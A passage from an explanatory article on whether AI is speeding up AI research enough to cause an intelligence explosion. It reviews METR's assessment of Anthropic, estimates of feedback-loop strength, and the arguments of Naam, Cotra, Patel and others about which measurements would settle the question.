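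Whether the loop is below the threshold therefore depends on growth rates that outsiders can't measure well. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill described the calibration as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how fast their efficiency is improving and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

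### Better at AI research or better at everything

The ECI is a single score, but the core loop depends only on the abilities that help to improve AI. The economists call these narrow capabilities, and they call the ones that affect the wider economy broad capabilities. An AI might become very good at making training code run faster without getting much better at running a hospital, for which it may lack good data.

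Efficiency could then accelerate while broad capabilities don't. In the earlier example, the total was 1.04. If each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.1 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 0.94, so their growth slows even as efficiency grows ever faster. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, especially in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new subjects from very few examples.

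Even within AI research, a single measure can be misleading. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that some recent models describe a "labour explosion", because they represent better AI as a larger number of equally capable workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under such models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

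Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. The acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

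He expressed each as a return, with a threshold of 1. For efficiency, he divided its growth rate by that of research staff and got 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, he used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. He estimated that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Counting only the gains due to software, he got a return of 3.45.

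Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the combinations, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warned that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which worried Ho, as well as Whitfill and Wu.

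The 49 per cent is consistent with the finding that the core loop is still too weak. The economists estimated how much a more capable model helps research now, while people still do part of it. Tadepalli asked whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in automation continued. A loop could be below the threshold today and pass it once AI does more of the work.

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his result, more than all the other inputs together. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

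## How much AI speeds up AI research, and what follows

AI companies can see how fast their own software is improving, but they publish little of the data. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let a team from METR study some of it, and most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other published figures for AI's effect on AI development range from less than 2 times to more than 45 times. They differ mainly because some measure how much code engineers produce, while others measure how productive researchers are, how fast algorithms improve, or how fast AI gets more capable overall.

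A large speed-up in coding can produce only a small speed-up in the growth of AI capability. Suppose AI lets researchers code eight times as fast, and coding used to take half their time. The other half takes as long as before, so they finish their work about 1.8 times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to research, this multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by √1.8, or about 1.3. If better algorithms supply half of the growth in capability and bigger training runs supply the rest, capability grows only about 17 per cent faster.

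### Code and the work that AI leads

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code. Anthropic's October securities filing put Claude's share above 90 per cent for September. It also said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two multiples are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Research is unlikely to have sped up that much in three months, so the volume of code has become a poor guide to how fast research is moving.

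In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the task has a clear score and doesn't require a model to decide what is worth doing.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of AI research and development AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on their judgement. AI could also lead a quarter of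 the work without making research much faster overall, if progress is limited by how quickly people do the rest.

### How much more researchers get done

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines researchers' productivity strictly. By this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if their company would do just as well without AI but with staff who could fit four hours of work into every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding. The post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were raising productivity that much.

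People usually answer a less precise question when they rate their own productivity. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These gains can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

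Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system, and on average said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

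Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the eightfold rise in code rather than on opinions. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. On that assumption, all the standard economic models he considered imply that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and researchers still divide their time evenly between them, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and others at METR disagree with it. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold rise comes from longer code rather than more work done.

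### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for the effect on the models themselves in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team had benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

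Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

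Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look unusually fast.

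After weighing this and unpublished evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra pace by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early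 signs that this might change.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about what the evidence showed.

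This matters especially for the rate claim. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders mostly can't see the details they would need to check this, such as how long experiments take and how much compute they use. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

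METR is somewhat independent of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

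Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models rule out explaining the data as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. In his view, the public models alone could still be explained that way. The internal models also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

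### What a doubling implies about research

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to the effect on algorithms and researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of growth per year, for a total of two. If total growth doubles to four while compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the original growth, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settled on a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

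Cotra then assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally to algorithmic research. On that assumption, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She therefore guessed that AI was by now making researchers about ten times as productive. This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but both figures are so rough that the agreement could be a coincidence.

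In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms had supplied 80 per cent of earlier growth, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate, which takes about five times as much labour. Kaplan still considered compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

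The second step depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which is the elasticity Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited researchers would only double the pace of software progress. A pace of 2.25 to 3 times would therefore imply a higher elasticity, unless the compute available for experiments also began to grow faster. METR's published finding concerns training compute, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

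Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

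### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, doesn't rely on data from inside a company. It is the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself might need only ten minutes.

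Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

High scores on checkable tasks can overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. In an earlier study listed among METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the software changes that passed automatic tests.

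Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that have no automatic check. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is part of AI research, so these failures suggest that people still decide much of what the faster coders work on.

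A rise in the number of discoveries would be a different kind of evidence. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Outsiders can count discoveries without help from AI companies. But a rise could come from greater effort as well as better AI, and a count gives a trivial result as much weight as an important one. The note came out before the autumn's mathematical results. Those results show that AI can make important discoveries, but not how much it speeds up AI research.

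### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, whose argument from computational complexity Gwern had criticised, doubts that AI speeding up AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepted that AI already helps to improve AI and expected much faster progress than in almost any other technology. But he estimated that even if AI did all the research, the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

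A loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, so one that is 5 to 10 times too weak turns each gain into a further gain of only 0.1 to 0.2. As in the Chicago reactor, the total effect of a gain from outside is then 1/(1 − k), where k is the strength of the loop:

- 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11
- 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

AI feedback would therefore make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster than it would be with people and hardware alone, and the pace would then level off. The economists' rough calibration implies a stronger feedback loop, at 9 per cent per index point, which is below the threshold of 15 by a factor of only about 1.7.

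Naam is pessimistic because he thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and he sees sharply diminishing returns behind the most impressive figures. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, so maintaining the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing down. Cotra agrees with much of this. She also thinks AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace, but she and Naam disagree about whether it will grow fast enough.

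He also argued in September, before METR published its assessment, that there were no signs of a runaway acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, the loop strength is then about 0.44, which is more than twice Naam's highest figure but well below 1. If we start instead from the estimate of 1.4 times for all developers and give AI the same share, the strength is about 0.24, close to Naam's range.

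This comparison treats the speed-up as permanent and the strength of the loop as constant, but neither is certain. Some of the gain may come from a one-off improvement in tools, which would make the loop weaker than the formula implies. The loop may also get stronger as AI takes over more of the research, so we can't tell from today's figure whether its strength will pass 1.

### The warning from AI pioneers

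The day after Naam's essay appeared, a group of researchers and policy experts published a paper warning that AI could soon automate its own development and cause an intelligence explosion. The group includes a co-founder of Anthropic, the chief scientists of Microsoft and OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid much of the foundation of modern AI. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) summarises their paper.

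In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as now. They estimate that once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, a single developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers. Davidson's figures showed that the effect of such a workforce depends on how well it can make up for scarce compute.

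The authors don't regard an explosion as certain. They say limited compute, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent it, and these overlap with Naam's reasons for doubting it. They argue for acting early because there would be little time to respond once it began. They ask for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, more government insight into how far companies have automated research, and ways to slow or pause that automation. Such measures could be worthwhile even if Naam is probably right, since being unprepared may do great harm.

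### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agreed with sceptics that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and lacks some basic ability to learn. But he argued that AI research is one of the exceptions because, as in mathematics, computers can check many of the results. AI can therefore become very good at it while remaining poor at ordinary jobs.

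Patel thinks this narrow skill would then produce general gains. He considers GPT-6 narrow too, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects AI researchers to make that much progress in a single year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this would be roughly six times the average pace since then, or about three times the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic.

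One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that improving a score requires someone to define it first. Turning a vague goal into a test that AI can't cheat is, she argued, most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered with examples of measures that already exist or would be hard to game:

- how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
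- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He added that good learning methods tend to be useful far beyond the problem they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates text and images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and now use them in many other fields. These cases support his view, but people chose which methods to pursue and found the new uses, and METR's results suggest that AI is still weak at that kind of choice.

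Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. The main advances were in filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Patel inferred that machine-learning researchers can improve data without expertise in medicine or law, and that an AI doing their job could too.

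His study fits Ho's explanation of recent software progress, but it covers only public datasets and the first stage of training. Later training for a particular profession may need examples and judgements from people who work in it. For instance, a hospital can't filter more web pages to find out whether a treatment plan worked. For such subjects, Patel's answer depends on whether a general learning method can learn from very few real cases.

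### Measurements that would favour each side

Some of this disagreement should be testable within a year or two. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for AI-led research and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 predicted 99 per cent automation around 2032.

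| Measurement | Result that would favour Naam | Result that would favour Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the capability index, including internal models | It settles at a new pace or slows down | It keeps speeding up |
| Algorithmic efficiency | It speeds up only when staff or compute grow faster | It speeds up while staff and compute grow steadily |
| AI-led share of research | The share approaches 100 per cent but progress hardly quickens | Progress quickens as the share rises |
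| Tasks that need judgement | Models still can't design useful evaluations | Researchers adopt evaluations that AI designed |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Gains stay mostly in code and mathematics | Better AI research also brings faster learning elsewhere |

Efficiency is the most informative of these measures, because a company can raise its capability scores by spending more. A fair test would compare growth in efficiency with growth in research staff and compute over the same months. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress from the public assessment, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison. The capability index is easier to publish, but Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the index's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to detect.

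Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, doesn't run out in the same way. OpenAI published the trend for its models in November 2026, and Kaplan released Anthropic's a month later. Both companies are considering it as a basis for limits on AI development. But the loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. If AI speeds up mainly that stage, the loss could keep falling at its usual rate while models get better at research much faster than before.
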